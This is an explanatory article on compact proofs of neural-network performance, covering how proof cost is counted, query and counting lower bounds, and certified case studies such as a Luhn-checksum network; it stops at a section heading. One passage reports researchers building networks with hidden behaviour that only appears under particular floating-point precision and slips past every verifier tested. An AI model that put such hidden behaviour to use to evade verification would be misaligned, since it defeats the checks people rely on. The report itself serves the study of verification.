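# Why a proof as large as a neural network can still be cheaper than running every input

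## What a proof about a network's behaviour is, and how its cost is counted

A compact proof is a mathematical guarantee about how a trained neural network performs, short enough that checking it takes far less work than running the network on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach on very small networks. It combines formal verification, which proves properties of software and hardware, with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's numbers into an algorithm that a person can follow. Because a proof covers all inputs, it can't miss a rare one on which the network behaves badly, as tests on a sample can. The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires, and most of the subject is about how to count it.

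A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The network applies them in layers, most of which multiply a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights. A language model takes as input a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and its vocabulary is the list of all possible tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector. Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which mixes information across tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*). A final step turns the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. Running the whole network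 once on one input is called a forward pass.

The network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely is about as small as a transformer can be. It reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention layer, no multi-layer perceptron, a vocabulary of 64 and vectors of length 32. Its matrices contain 8,320 weights in total.

### Claims and certificates

A behavioural claim about a network M needs a distribution D of inputs t with their correct answers l, a scoring function f, and a number b. It then takes the form

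E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

where E stands for the average over D. In the four-number example every sequence is equally likely and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is simply the accuracy, and a claim might be that the accuracy is at least 95%. Other choices of f give claims about other things, provided someone can write the score down formally. How much a claim is worth in practice depends heavily on the choice of D.

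A certificate is data that lets a checker confirm such a claim. It counts as a proof if the check is sound, meaning that it can never accept a false claim. A sound proof can still be uninformative. For example, a proof that a network's accuracy is at least 0% is sound and doesn't require examining the network, but the bound is vacuous because it holds for every network. Gross and colleagues therefore also measure a proof's tightness, which is the ratio of the proved bound b to the true average score.

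Ladner and Althoff searched for failures instead, looking for rewordings of a sentence that would change the features an interpretability tool picks out of a model. Finding a bad rewording shows that agreement can fall at least that far, but only a sound bound can settle whether another rewording would lower it further.

### The two parts of a proof

Gross and colleagues build each proof from a computation, C, and an argument about it, Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q proves that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. Running C on the network of interest gives b, and the complete proof is Q together with the step-by-step record of that run.

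Brute-force enumeration is a proof of this kind. In Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a slide deck on the same work, C is five lines of code that loop over every possible sequence, count the ones where the network's answer equals the true maximum, and divide by the number of sequences. The argument that this gives a valid bound is so short that the slides leave it as an exercise. In the paper it takes a couple of sentences, because the output of C and the accuracy are the same number by definition. If C takes shortcuts, Q must prove that none of them overstates the accuracy.

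Almost all of a proof's length lies in the record of the run. Q is a fixed piece of mathematics that mentions no particular weights, so it stays the same size whether the network has eight thousand of them or eight billion. The record grows with the network because a computation that bounds the behaviour of specific weights has to read them. Even for a network of only 8,320 weights, the written argument is negligible by comparison, since the useful computations with the fewest operations in the paper still take around two million.

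Proof length means the number of operations needed to check the proof. Gross and colleagues report it both as a growth rate, in terms of vocabulary size, input length and vector length, and as an estimated count of floating-point operations. They do not count the work of finding the proof. If a proof relies on decomposing a matrix into simpler parts, for instance, they count only the operations needed to confirm that the parts multiply back to the original. They also allow only formal systems in which checking time is proportional to proof length. Otherwise a proof of a few symbols could require an enormous calculation to check.

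This scheme falls short of full rigour only because Q assumes exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds. Gross and colleagues describe two small error terms that one would have to bound and subtract from b, but they leave that work for later, so their results are proofs up to rounding. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition on the size of the sums inside a network under which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding errors, so running every input is a strict proof.

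### Weights, inputs and the price of enumeration

Let P be the number of weights and N the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of v tokens and inputs of length k, N is vᵏ. A forward pass uses each weight about once per token, so brute-force enumeration takes roughly N × P operations, ignoring a factor of k for the tokens in each input and some smaller terms. For mixture-of-experts models, P overstates the work per token, because these models use only some of their weights on each one. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview by Filan, Gross gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has between 600 and 700 billion weights but takes about as much computation to run as a 40-billion-weight model.

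The table compares the four-number network with the same design extended to twenty numbers and with a language model assumed, for illustration, to have ten billion weights.

| Setting | v | k | Weights P | Inputs N | N × P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 4 numbers | 64 | 4 | 8,320 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Largest of 20 numbers | 64 | 20 | 8,832 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Language model | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | 10⁴⁷⁰⁹ |

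There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences of length four, and Gross told Filan that running them all takes about a minute. There are 64²⁰, or 2¹²⁰, sequences of length twenty, but the network for that length is only 6% larger. Each additional position adds one vector of 32 weights to the network and multiplies the number of inputs by 64. Nearly everything that follows about how much computation a proof can save depends on this difference in growth.

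The operation counts in the paper run higher than N × P: about 2⁴⁷ for four numbers, where the product gives 2³⁷, and about 2¹⁴⁸ for twenty, where it gives 2¹³³. The missing factor of k explains part of the difference. For the comparison it hardly matters, because two or three more tokens of input would raise the cost by as much. Gross and colleagues put 2¹⁴⁸ operations at about 2⁷⁰ times what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. (In the interview Gross likened the job to training GPT-4, which is far too low on the paper's own figures.)

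In the last row, ten billion weights raise the exponent only from 4,699 to 4,709. Checking a model-sized proof, one whose length is roughly proportional to P, could involve using every weight a thousand times and still take only 10¹³ operations, which is vastly fewer than enumeration requires and easy for a single modern chip. This arithmetic shows that such a proof would be quick to check, not that one exists for a given network. Such proofs do exist for some networks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network of 31,298 weights, which a language model had written to verify card numbers, on all 10¹⁶ possible inputs in a tenth of a second.

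### What a proof buys without any understanding

Anyone can write proofs between the empty proof of 0% and full enumeration without knowing how the network works. If someone runs the network on half the inputs and it gets them all right, its accuracy is at least 50%. The other half count as wrong because they haven't been checked. If the network does make mistakes, the person writing the proof can use only inputs that it gets right. Gross described the result to Filan as a straight line. The bound rises in proportion to the number of runs until it reaches the true accuracy, after which more runs don't raise it.

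For the four-number network, each percentage point of proven accuracy takes about 168,000 forward passes, which is feasible. For the twenty-number network, a trillion forward passes would prove an accuracy of at least 0.00000000000000000000008%, even if the network answered correctly every time. A random sample of a few thousand inputs would give a far better estimate of the real accuracy, but the estimate would have some chance of error, so it would not be a proof.

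The line depends on the score having a minimum. Accuracy on an unexamined input can't be below zero, so a partial enumeration always proves a lower bound on average accuracy. If the penalty has no upper limit, as with the logarithmic loss used to train language models, a single unexamined input could in principle make the average arbitrarily bad. A partial enumeration then can't bound the average unless another argument limits the loss on the remaining inputs.

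Any proof above the line, with a higher bound for the same number of operations, has to use some fact about how the weights produce the answers, which is why interpretability researchers took an interest. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) treats the length of a proof as a measure of how good an explanation is, on the grounds that someone who understands a network better should be able to write a shorter proof that it performs well. A vague or mistaken account of the mechanism will either fail to give a valid bound or give a poor one.

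### A short description is not a short proof

This is a form of data compression, but a short description of the network doesn't make a proof. A network is already a compressed form of its input-output behaviour. The 8,320 weights of the four-number network determine its outputs for 16.8 million inputs. An even shorter description is the three-word phrase "computes the maximum". Gross gave Filan this example to explain why he doesn't measure an explanation by how briefly it describes the network. The phrase describes the input-output behaviour but not how these particular weights produce it, so it doesn't help a checker confirm that the weights fit the description. It also isn't quite true here, since the trained networks get on average 0.08% of sequences wrong.

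A compact proof shortens the record of running the network on every input, which takes N × P operations by brute force. Filan was not convinced that this differs much from shortening the network. The proofs he had seen replaced the real weights with something simpler and then bounded the difference, which looks a lot like compressing the model. Gross answered that the replacement can be larger than the original. His example was the crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers at once as a sum of a few features from a long shared list. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a list of 1,536 features for a model whose vectors have length 768. Few of the features are active on any one input, which can reduce the computation. Suppose an explanation contains ten times as many numbers as the network but uses only one in a hundred of them on each input.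 Following it then takes a tenth as much computation per input as a forward pass. The work of proving that the explanation matches the network can cancel this saving, and so far it does for crosscoders on whole models, because the error terms are too large.

Enumeration over a dataset takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights times the number of data points. Gross would also like proofs to get down to the number of weights plus the number of data points. Such a proof would go over the weights once to establish what the network does and over the data once to see what that implies for the score, without ever running the network on the data. With 10¹¹ weights and 10¹² data points, the product is 10²³ and the sum is about 10¹². Filan remarked that this is just the time it takes to look at everything, and that doing better would require knowing in advance that some of it can be ignored.

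For a claim about a fixed collection of texts, the sum is a natural goal, because the texts and their correct continuations follow no rule that would let a proof skip them. The sum is too large for a claim about every sequence of a given length, because the data term is then N itself. At twenty tokens, a list of all 10³⁶ inputs is too long even to read once. The proof has to count inputs in groups, with one check covering a great many of them, and its length falls to the size of the model only if the number of groups does too.

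## Why most functions have no certificate shorter than their full table

Two standard arguments from theoretical computer science suggest that no check could cover a great many inputs at once. Both are correct, but each depends on a premise that fails once the network's weights are available. The first is that a checker with access only to a network's outputs must examine nearly all of them. The second is that possible functions vastly outnumber short certificates, so most functions cannot have one.

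### A checker that can only ask for answers

Suppose the checker can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the network. We can write the network's record as a string of N bits, one for each possible input, with a 1 if the network fails on that input and a 0 otherwise. Each query reveals one bit, and claiming that the network never fails means claiming that every bit is 0.

Arora and Barak (2006), in *Complexity Theory*, use an adversary argument to prove that checking whether an N-bit string contains a 1 takes N queries. An opponent makes up the string as the checker reads it, answering 0 to each of the first N − 1 queries. The last bit could still be 0 or 1, so the checker can't stop before reading it. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers were all 0.

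Buhrman and de Wolf (2000), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, consider how many bits a proof needs when someone who knows the whole string chooses which bits to reveal. Proving that the network never fails still takes all N bits, though one bit can prove that it fails somewhere by identifying a failing input.

A certificate that the accuracy is at least b must show about bN correct answers. If it shows fewer than bN, a second network could give the same answers on every input shown and wrong answers on all the others. That network's accuracy is below b, so a sound checker must reject the claim for it. The checker receives the same information in both cases, so it must also reject the claim for the original network, even if that network never makes a mistake. Showing bN correct answers is also sufficient. *Applications of the Adversary Method in Quantum Query Algorithms*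 (2014) gives the general result that certifying that a string contains at least k ones takes k of its entries.

The straight line that Gross described to Filan, on which proven accuracy rises in proportion to the number of runs, is therefore the best that anyone can do with queries alone. Randomness doesn't rescue the claim that a network never fails. A checker that picks its queries at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs at least N/3 of them, because a lone failure is too easy to miss. (Random sampling does much better at estimating an average.)

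Some claims about a long string can be proved with far fewer queries. Arora and Barak also consider a graph of m points, where each bit of the string records whether two of the points are linked. An adversary can force a checker to query every pair before it can determine whether the graph is connected. But someone who knows the graph can prove that it is connected by pointing to m − 1 links that join all the points. With 1,000 points, the checker then needs 999 queries instead of 499,500. Behavioural claims can't be proved this way, because they concern every input, or a stated share of them, and a correct answer on one input implies nothing about the next.

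### Reading the weights

The proof needs a second network that matches the original on every query the checker makes but differs on some other input, so that the checker can't distinguish the two. The weights determine the answer on every input, so two networks that answer differently anywhere must have different weights. A checker that can read the weights can therefore distinguish them, and the bound of bN queries no longer applies.

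Gross and colleagues did prove accuracy in fewer operations than running every input would take. One of their proofs for the four-number task uses the matrices to bound separate parts of the computation. It establishes an accuracy of about 95%, on average over 151 trained networks, in roughly 2²⁵ operations. At one operation per weight per token, that is enough for about a thousand forward passes, which would prove an accuracy of only 0.006% if the network were treated as a black box.

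Such a proof usually explains only part of what the network computes, and it must allow an adversary to set the rest to whatever values would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues measure how much freedom this leaves the adversary by counting the dimensions of the space of functions that the proof must cover. For brute force there are about 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 scores on each of the 64⁴ inputs. The 95% proof leaves about 2¹⁴ dimensions that the adversary could still tamper with, too few to change each answer separately.

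### More functions than certificates

The counting argument doesn't involve queries, so it seems to apply even to a checker that can see everything. A function that maps n bits to yes or no has a full table of 2ⁿ rows with one output bit in each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. That makes 16 functions for n = 2 and more than four billion for n = 5.

There are 2^(L+1) − 1 strings of at most L bits. If each certificate must identify a single function, at most that many functions can have a certificate of L bits or fewer. If L is eleven less than the table's length in bits, fewer than one function in a thousand has a certificate that short. Almost every function therefore needs a certificate about as long as its table.

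A cleverer format for the certificates wouldn't change this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a program can exploit any computable regularity. Li and Vitányi (2008), in *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, contrast the number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes a few symbols to write, with thousand-bit numbers that have no description much shorter than themselves. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines a string as c-incompressible if its shortest program is at most c bits shorter than the string itself. Counting again shows that most strings are like this. For strings of m bits, there are 2^(m−c) − 1 programs shorter than m − c bits, and each prints at most one string, so at least 2ᵐ − 2^(m−c) + 1 of the 2ᵐ strings are c-incompressible. At least half of all strings therefore can't be shortened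 by more than one bit, and at least three quarters can't be shortened by more than two. A function's table is a string of 2ⁿ bits, so the same proportions hold for tables.

### Shannon's count of circuits

Claude Shannon applied the idea to hardware in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). In the modern version, a circuit is built from gates that each compute the AND, OR or NOT of earlier results, and its size is the number of gates. Circuits resemble neural networks more than strings do, because circuits and networks both compute an answer in small steps from a fixed set of parts.

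Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, proves the result in half a page. To describe a circuit with S gates, one has to state for each gate which of the three operations it performs and where its two inputs come from. A source can be any of the S gates, the n input bits or the constants 0 and 1, so there are at most 3(S + n + 2)² possibilities per gate. One also has to name the gate that gives the final answer. Renumbering the gates leaves the function unchanged, which allows a division by S!, the number of ways to renumber them. After some simplification, circuits of at most S gates compute no more than

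(12eS)^(S+1)

different functions, where e is about 2.718. This is a negligible share of 2^(2ⁿ) until S comes close to 2ⁿ/n. For n = 20, that is about 52,000 gates. Putting S = 50,000 into the formula gives fewer than one function in 2^16,000.

Each gate takes about n bits to write down, so a circuit of 2ⁿ/n gates takes about 2ⁿ bits, or one for each row of the table. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) treats the circuit as a compressed version of the table and finds that at this size the compression ratio approaches 1, meaning almost no compression. Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, also gives Oleg Lupanov's matching construction from 1958, which builds a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates for any function of n bits. For most functions, then, even the smallest circuit takes about as much space to write down as the table.

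Counting shows that nearly all functions need exponentially many gates, but it doesn't identify which ones. Jukna pointed out in 2012 that nobody could yet prove that any explicitly defined function needs more gates than some fixed multiple of n. Similarly, according to *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, no one can ever prove more than finitely many individual strings incompressible. Proving that a string is compressible is easier, because it only takes a short program that prints the string. A network's weights, together with the code that runs the network, are a program of this kind.

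### A network with twenty bits of input

With n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. A network with a fixed design and 8,000 weights of 16 bits each has 128,000 bits of weights, so it can compute at most 2^128,000 different functions, which is at most one in 2^920,576 of the total.

The counting argument assumes that the function could be any of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions. That assumption fails here because a small network can't compute most of them. The network's function has a description about an eighth as long as its table, whether the weights are trained or random.

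The size gap between the table and the network widens quickly as inputs get longer. For finding the largest of twenty numbers, the table has about 8 × 10³⁶ bits, at 6 bits per answer, while the network has about 280,000 bits of weights, at 32 bits per weight.

Allowing some errors wouldn't shorten the certificate much for arbitrary functions. Suppose a certificate for a function of 20 bits can be wrong on up to 5% of the rows. About 2^300,000 tables are that close to any given table, so one certificate can cover at most that many functions. Dividing the total number of functions by 2^300,000 shows that most still need certificates of around 748,000 bits, or 71% of the table. A function that can be described this accurately in 128,000 bits has to be unusual in some way, as any function that a small network computes is.

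### What counting leaves open

The counting argument applies to certificates that must identify one function among all possible ones. In a proof about a network, the weights already specify the function, so "This network's accuracy is at least 95%" is a single statement about known numbers that is either true or false. The answer is one bit of information, so the counting argument can't show that the proof must be long. If the proof is long, the cause is the computation needed to reach the answer.

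Counting also can't show that a short proof exists. If there are only 2^128,000 networks, 128,000 bits are enough to name any one of them, but not necessarily to certify its accuracy, because a name isn't evidence of how the network performs. A checker could look up the name in a list of all the networks and their accuracies, but the list would have 2^128,000 entries, and someone would have to prove each one. Counting functions can't determine whether small networks always have short proofs, because that is a question about the difficulty of computation.

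### A network that stores a random table

The saving can also disappear for a network whose weights are fully visible. Suppose someone fills in the table for n = 20 by tossing a coin for each row, and a network memorises the result. The table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Since the weights describe the table, they must take up about a million bits, or around 65,500 weights of 16 bits each. A network that gets 95% of the rows right still needs about 47,000 weights. A trained network could well use more than these minimums.

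Reading the weights once now takes about as much work as reading the table, and the checker has to read the table too. For a task such as finding the largest number, the right answers follow from a short rule, but here they are the results of coin tosses. The adversary argument therefore applies to the right answers too. If the checker hasn't read the right answer for some row, an adversary can change it so that the network's answer is wrong. A proof of accuracy b therefore has to consult at least bN rows, even if the checker understands the weights perfectly.

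If each forward pass uses every weight, running the network on every input takes 2²⁰ × 2¹⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, operations, and a model-sized proof would still be much shorter. But each additional bit of input doubles the number of weights as well as the number of inputs, so brute force takes roughly the square of the number of steps a model-sized proof would take. In the largest-number networks, where the number of weights barely grows with input length, brute force takes exponentially more steps than the proof. Most of the remaining computation for the memorised table comes from using 65,500 weights to look up a single bit. If the network kept its table in order and used only the weights that lead to the relevant row, a run could take about 20 steps. Running every input would then take some 20 million steps, not far above the million or so needed to read the table.

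No network can memorise a random table for long inputs, since the table for twenty numbers would need 8 × 10³⁶ bits. A network can memorise the answers for a limited list of inputs and behave arbitrarily on the rest. For a list of K inputs of n bits each, Jukna shows that a circuit needs about K/log₂K gates, plus a term proportional to n, and that for most lists no smaller circuit works. This size depends on how many answers the circuit has to store and hardly at all on how many inputs are possible. By the same reasoning, a language model with ten billion 16-bit weights can store at most 1.6 × 10¹¹ random yes-or-no answers. A proof that those answers are right must check them one by one, so any large saving has to come from behaviour that follows a rule.

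## How shared structure lets one check cover many inputs

A rule shortens a proof only if the network puts many inputs through the same steps. The proof can then divide the inputs into cases, which are groups that it treats together with a single check. Suppose case j holds a share pⱼ of the inputs, and one check shows that the network scores at least bⱼ on all of them. The average score is then at least

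p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₘbₘ

after m checks, where enumeration would need N. Gross told Filan that proofs about networks generally begin with a division like this. The shares enter only in the last step, so someone who cares more about some inputs than others can change the weighting and keep the rest of the proof, though the bound may get much worse. Filan suggested that the saving exists because a network doesn't treat every input completely differently. Gross agreed, and added that this is also why anyone expects a network to generalise.

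Bhattacharjee and colleagues give unusually explicit examples. A language model wrote their card-number network and 14 other small networks from plain-language specifications, without training them. The researchers certified 12 of the 15 as exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after a correction, and none of the proofs took much more than a minute.

### A checksum with 10¹⁶ possible inputs

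The card network takes 16 digits and outputs whether they pass the Luhn test, a checksum that catches typing errors in card numbers. The test doubles every second digit and, if the result has two digits, adds those digits together, so 7 becomes 14 and then 5. The number passes if these results and the unchanged digits add up to a multiple of ten.

The input has ten entries for each of the 16 positions, with a 1 for the digit at that position and a 0 for the other nine. These 160 entries feed 192 hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The two output scores, for "valid" and "invalid", are weighted sums of the hidden units. Counting the constants, the network has 31,298 weights.

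The hidden units in use all have the same incoming weights, which give each digit its contribution to the Luhn total. Each unit therefore receives that total, S, plus its own constant. The output layer can use these units to pick out multiples of ten. For example, if relu(x) is x with negative values replaced by zero, then relu(S − 9) − 2 relu(S − 10) + relu(S − 11) is 1 when S is 10 and 0 at every other whole number.

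The proof is a dynamic programme, a method that builds a result in stages and stores each intermediate result only once. It works through the digits from left to right and keeps a list of the sums that the hidden units could have reached so far. With each entry it stores the total prescribed by the Luhn rule, modulo ten. The first digit gives ten entries. Adding each possible second digit to each entry gives 100 results, but only 19 are different, because pairs such as 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same total. The programme merges the duplicates before moving on to the third digit.

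Two beginnings of a card number can be merged safely if they give the same hidden sums and the same remainder. The earlier digits affect the rest of the network's computation only through the hidden sums, and they affect the right answer only through the remainder. Any continuation that leads to a mistake after one beginning therefore leads to the same mistake after the other.

Each position contributes between 0 and 9, so after p digits there are 9p + 1 possible totals. After all 16 there are 145, from 0 to 144. The programme tries ten digits from every entry on the list at every position, which makes

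10 × (1 + 10 + 19 + … + 136) = 10,960

transitions. It then computes the output scores for the 145 final totals and compares them with the rule. The cases are very uneven: only one string has a total of 0, while more than 3 × 10¹⁴ strings have a total of 72.

Each transition updates 192 hidden sums, so the whole check takes a little over two million operations, or about 70 per weight, which is why it finished in a tenth of a second. Running the network on all 10¹⁶ strings would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or more than 300 years at a million forward passes per second. A checksum on n digits has 45n² − 35n transitions. Doubling the length to 32 digits would roughly quadruple the number of transitions, to 44,960, while the number of strings would rise to 10³².

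Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the digits are random, the chance that the number is valid stays at one in ten until the last digit is known, no matter which 15 are known first. The proof is short because the earlier digits matter only through their total, not because it ignores any of them.

### Irrelevant, interchangeable and separate inputs

The routing network shows the simplest way to merge inputs. It reads a 32-bit internet address and picks an outgoing port according to a table of address prefixes. No prefix in the table is longer than 20 bits, and all the weights leading from the other 12 bits are exactly zero. Changing those 12 bits can't affect the network's answer or the right answer, so checking one pattern of the first 20 bits covers 4,096 addresses. The checker ran all 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, in 23 seconds instead of going through all 2³² addresses.

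Random testing did worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 200 copies of the network, each with one altered weight, and 158 of the copies gave a wrong answer for at least one address. A test on 20,000 random addresses missed 29 of the faulty copies because some routes apply to only a tiny fraction of addresses.

The Sudoku network reads a completely filled grid and decides whether every row, column and box contains each digit once. There are 27 of these groups and nine digits, and the network has a hidden unit for each of the 243 combinations of group and digit. A unit outputs 1 if its digit is missing from its group and 0 otherwise. Because the unit gives its nine cells equal weight, only the number of times the digit occurs matters. That number ranges from zero to nine, which leaves ten possibilities to consider instead of the 9⁹, or about 387 million, ways to fill the group.

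To certify the network, a program compares all 177,878 weights with the pattern they should follow. A counting argument shows that any network with this pattern is correct. If nine cells contain all nine digits, no digit can occur twice, so a grid is valid exactly when no unit outputs 1. This covers all 9⁸¹ filled grids, about 2 × 10⁷⁷, in less than a second. The proof is about as large as the model, with one comparison per weight. Trained networks can have subtler symmetries that are harder to exploit, for instance in modular arithmetic.

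A proof can also handle parts of the input separately when their effects add up. If a sum has one term for each of 16 digits, and each digit can vary freely, the sum is largest when every term takes its largest value. Finding that maximum requires checking 160 numbers rather than 10¹⁶ strings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this to show that the absolute values of the terms in any hidden unit of the card network never add up to more than 289. If the parts can't all take their largest values at once, the same calculation still gives a valid bound, though it may be loose. Proofs about trained transformers depend heavily on bounds of this kind.

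### Local rules that repeat

Some networks apply the same weights at every position, so one check can cover inputs of every size. The shortest-path network works on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Each link has a whole-number length from 1 to 5. Every point holds a number, which starts at 4,096 for the starting point and 0 for all the others. In each round, for every point, the network subtracts the length of each of its links from the number held at the other end. If the largest result is greater than the point's own number, it replaces that number. A point's distance from the start is 4,096 minus its final number.

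The checker confirms that the weights compute "the larger of the two" by trying all 4,097 values that a point can hold against all 4,102 values that can arrive from a neighbour. This is about 17 million pairs and takes two seconds. If every number is right for routes of at most t links, then one more round makes it right for routes of at most t + 1. By induction, with enough rounds, the result holds for every graph, however large. Running every graph could not prove this, because there are infinitely many.

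The proof also shows where the network fails. Numbers in the network can't drop below 0, so any distance above 4,096 comes out as 4,096. On a chain of links of length 5, the 819th point is at distance 4,095 and the 820th at 4,100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that the first error would occur at the 820th point, and it did. The network had passed every earlier test, but those tests could not have revealed the error because they used graphs of up to 200 points, where no distance exceeds 995.

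A gene-finding network applies the same rule at every step and carries a small internal memory from one step to the next. It reads DNA three letters at a time, so each step has 64 possible inputs. A search found that the memory can reach only three states, so checking 3 × 64 = 192 transitions covers DNA of any length.

| Network | Weights | Inputs covered | Why inputs can share a check | What the checker goes through | Time |
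|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card checksum | 31,298 | 10¹⁶ strings | Small running total | 10,960 transitions, 145 totals | 0.1 s |
| Routing | 1,320 | 2³² addresses | 12 irrelevant bits | 2²⁰ patterns | 23 s |
| Sudoku | 177,878 | 9⁸¹ grids | Interchangeable cells | Every weight once | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | 177 | Graphs of every size | Repeated local rule | 17 million pairs | 2 s |
| Gene finder | 6,889 | DNA of every length | Repeated rule, three states | 192 transitions | under 1 s |
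| 8-bit arithmetic | 8,840 | 327,680 inputs | None needed | Every input | 4.5 s |

### When to run every input

The last network in the table performs five operations, including addition and subtraction, on pairs of 8-bit numbers. There are 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 inputs, and the checker runs them all. A cleverer proof could save at most 4.5 seconds, and someone would have to write a mathematical argument that others would have to trust. Running every input also gives the exact score and a list of every failure, whereas a proof by cases may give only a lower bound on the score. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a day-of-the-week network on every date from 1600 to 2399, it was off by one day on all of them because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5.

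At the same speed, running every input would take more than three days for 16-bit numbers and about 40 million years for 32-bit numbers.

### Exact proofs and inexact arithmetic

Like the proofs of Gross and colleagues, these arguments assume exact arithmetic. But the common 32-bit format keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which can vary between machines or runs.

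A proof about real numbers can therefore be false for the network as it runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found altered images that changed the answers of trained image classifiers, even though a program that verifies robustness had ruled such images out. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed it.

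The condition that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use to rule out rounding errors applies to each unit separately. All the terms that a unit adds up, including its constant, must be whole multiples of some power of two, and their absolute values, counted in those multiples, must sum to at most 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The numbers must also stay within the 32-bit format's range of exponents. If this holds for every unit and every input, then every partial sum is a whole number of these multiples that the format stores exactly, whatever the order of addition. A proof about exact arithmetic is then also a proof about the running network. For the card network, the largest sums are 289 in the first layer and 44,405 in the second.

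The condition assumes ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In a 16-bit format, the shortest-path network goes wrong at the first link, because that format can't store 4,096 − 5 = 4,091. The condition also fails for weights such as 0.01, which have no short binary form. For such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error layer by layer. Their income-tax network computes a function made of straight segments, so checking the ends of each segment covers every income in between. In exact arithmetic, the network is within about two cents of the right tax for incomes up to $2 million. Allowing for the worst possible rounding weakens the guarantee to $1.90, though the actual error at whole-dollar incomes never exceeded 18 cents.

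### Written networks and trained ones

These are arguably easy cases, because the language model put the structure there on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their proofs take little computation because the weights are small whole numbers and few units are active. The proofs are still valid, since the checker reads the weights and assumes nothing about where they came from. They show that a huge number of inputs doesn't by itself make certification take a lot of computation, but they don't show that training produces networks with so few cases.

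Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks with the same architectures. On the card checksum, the trained networks never did better than chance, even with ten million examples, so there was nothing to certify. Trained maze networks, four times as wide as the written one, got about 99% of cells right on 10-by-10 mazes and almost none on 30-by-30 ones. They had not learned a rule that works at every position, so no proof that they are correct at all sizes could exist. The trained Sudoku networks got every test grid right, but nobody has certified them, and their weights need not follow the simple pattern of the written network.

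A trained network that computes card totals would probably do so only approximately. If each digit's contribution were off by a slightly different amount, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 would no longer match exactly, and there might be as many different totals as strings. The proof would then have to group nearly equal totals. If no contribution were off by more than 0.01, every total would be within 0.16 of a whole number, and 145 groups would still be enough, provided the output layer tolerated the spread.

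Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, reached this limit with a trained neuron that tells handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 black or white pixels. Their method merges equal running sums, as in the card example, and the work it does is proportional to the number of pixels times the total size of the weights, measured in whole units. Each extra decimal digit of precision makes those units ten times smaller and multiplies the work by up to ten. With weights rounded to two digits, the neuron was 98.6% accurate and the method covered all 2²⁵⁶ images, but the result holds only for the rounded neuron, not the original. With five digits, the method ran out of memory every time.

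Another approach is to design the network so that training can only produce discrete steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, forced their networks to move between a fixed set of states, which let them prove the learned algorithms correct on any input. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained attention layers that pass on only the results of comparisons between counts. The task was to chain statements about family relations, and the training texts had at most 16 statements. Each trained layer amounts to a finite table, and two finite checks proved that all 23 layers that learned the task are correct for texts of any length. The proofs assume that the family relations contain no cycles and that the language model feeding the layer has read each sentence correctly.

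Such a proof may cover only something derived from the trained network, not the network itself. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted small finite-state machines from networks trained on arithmetic and proved that the machines are right for numbers of any length. To extend the result to the networks themselves, they needed further assumptions, which they supported with experiments but did not prove.

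Less restrictive designs can also work. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, trained ordinary real-valued weights with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. They proved that if a network of their design comes close enough to the lowest possible penalised error on a few small graphs, it computes shortest paths of up to a fixed number of links on graphs of any size, with a small proportional error. This holds because so few non-zero weights can fit those graphs in only one way. Their trained network met the condition. The design still helped a lot, since each layer already took a minimum over neighbouring points, as the standard shortest-path algorithm does.

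## Splitting a small transformer's computation into pairs and triples of tokens

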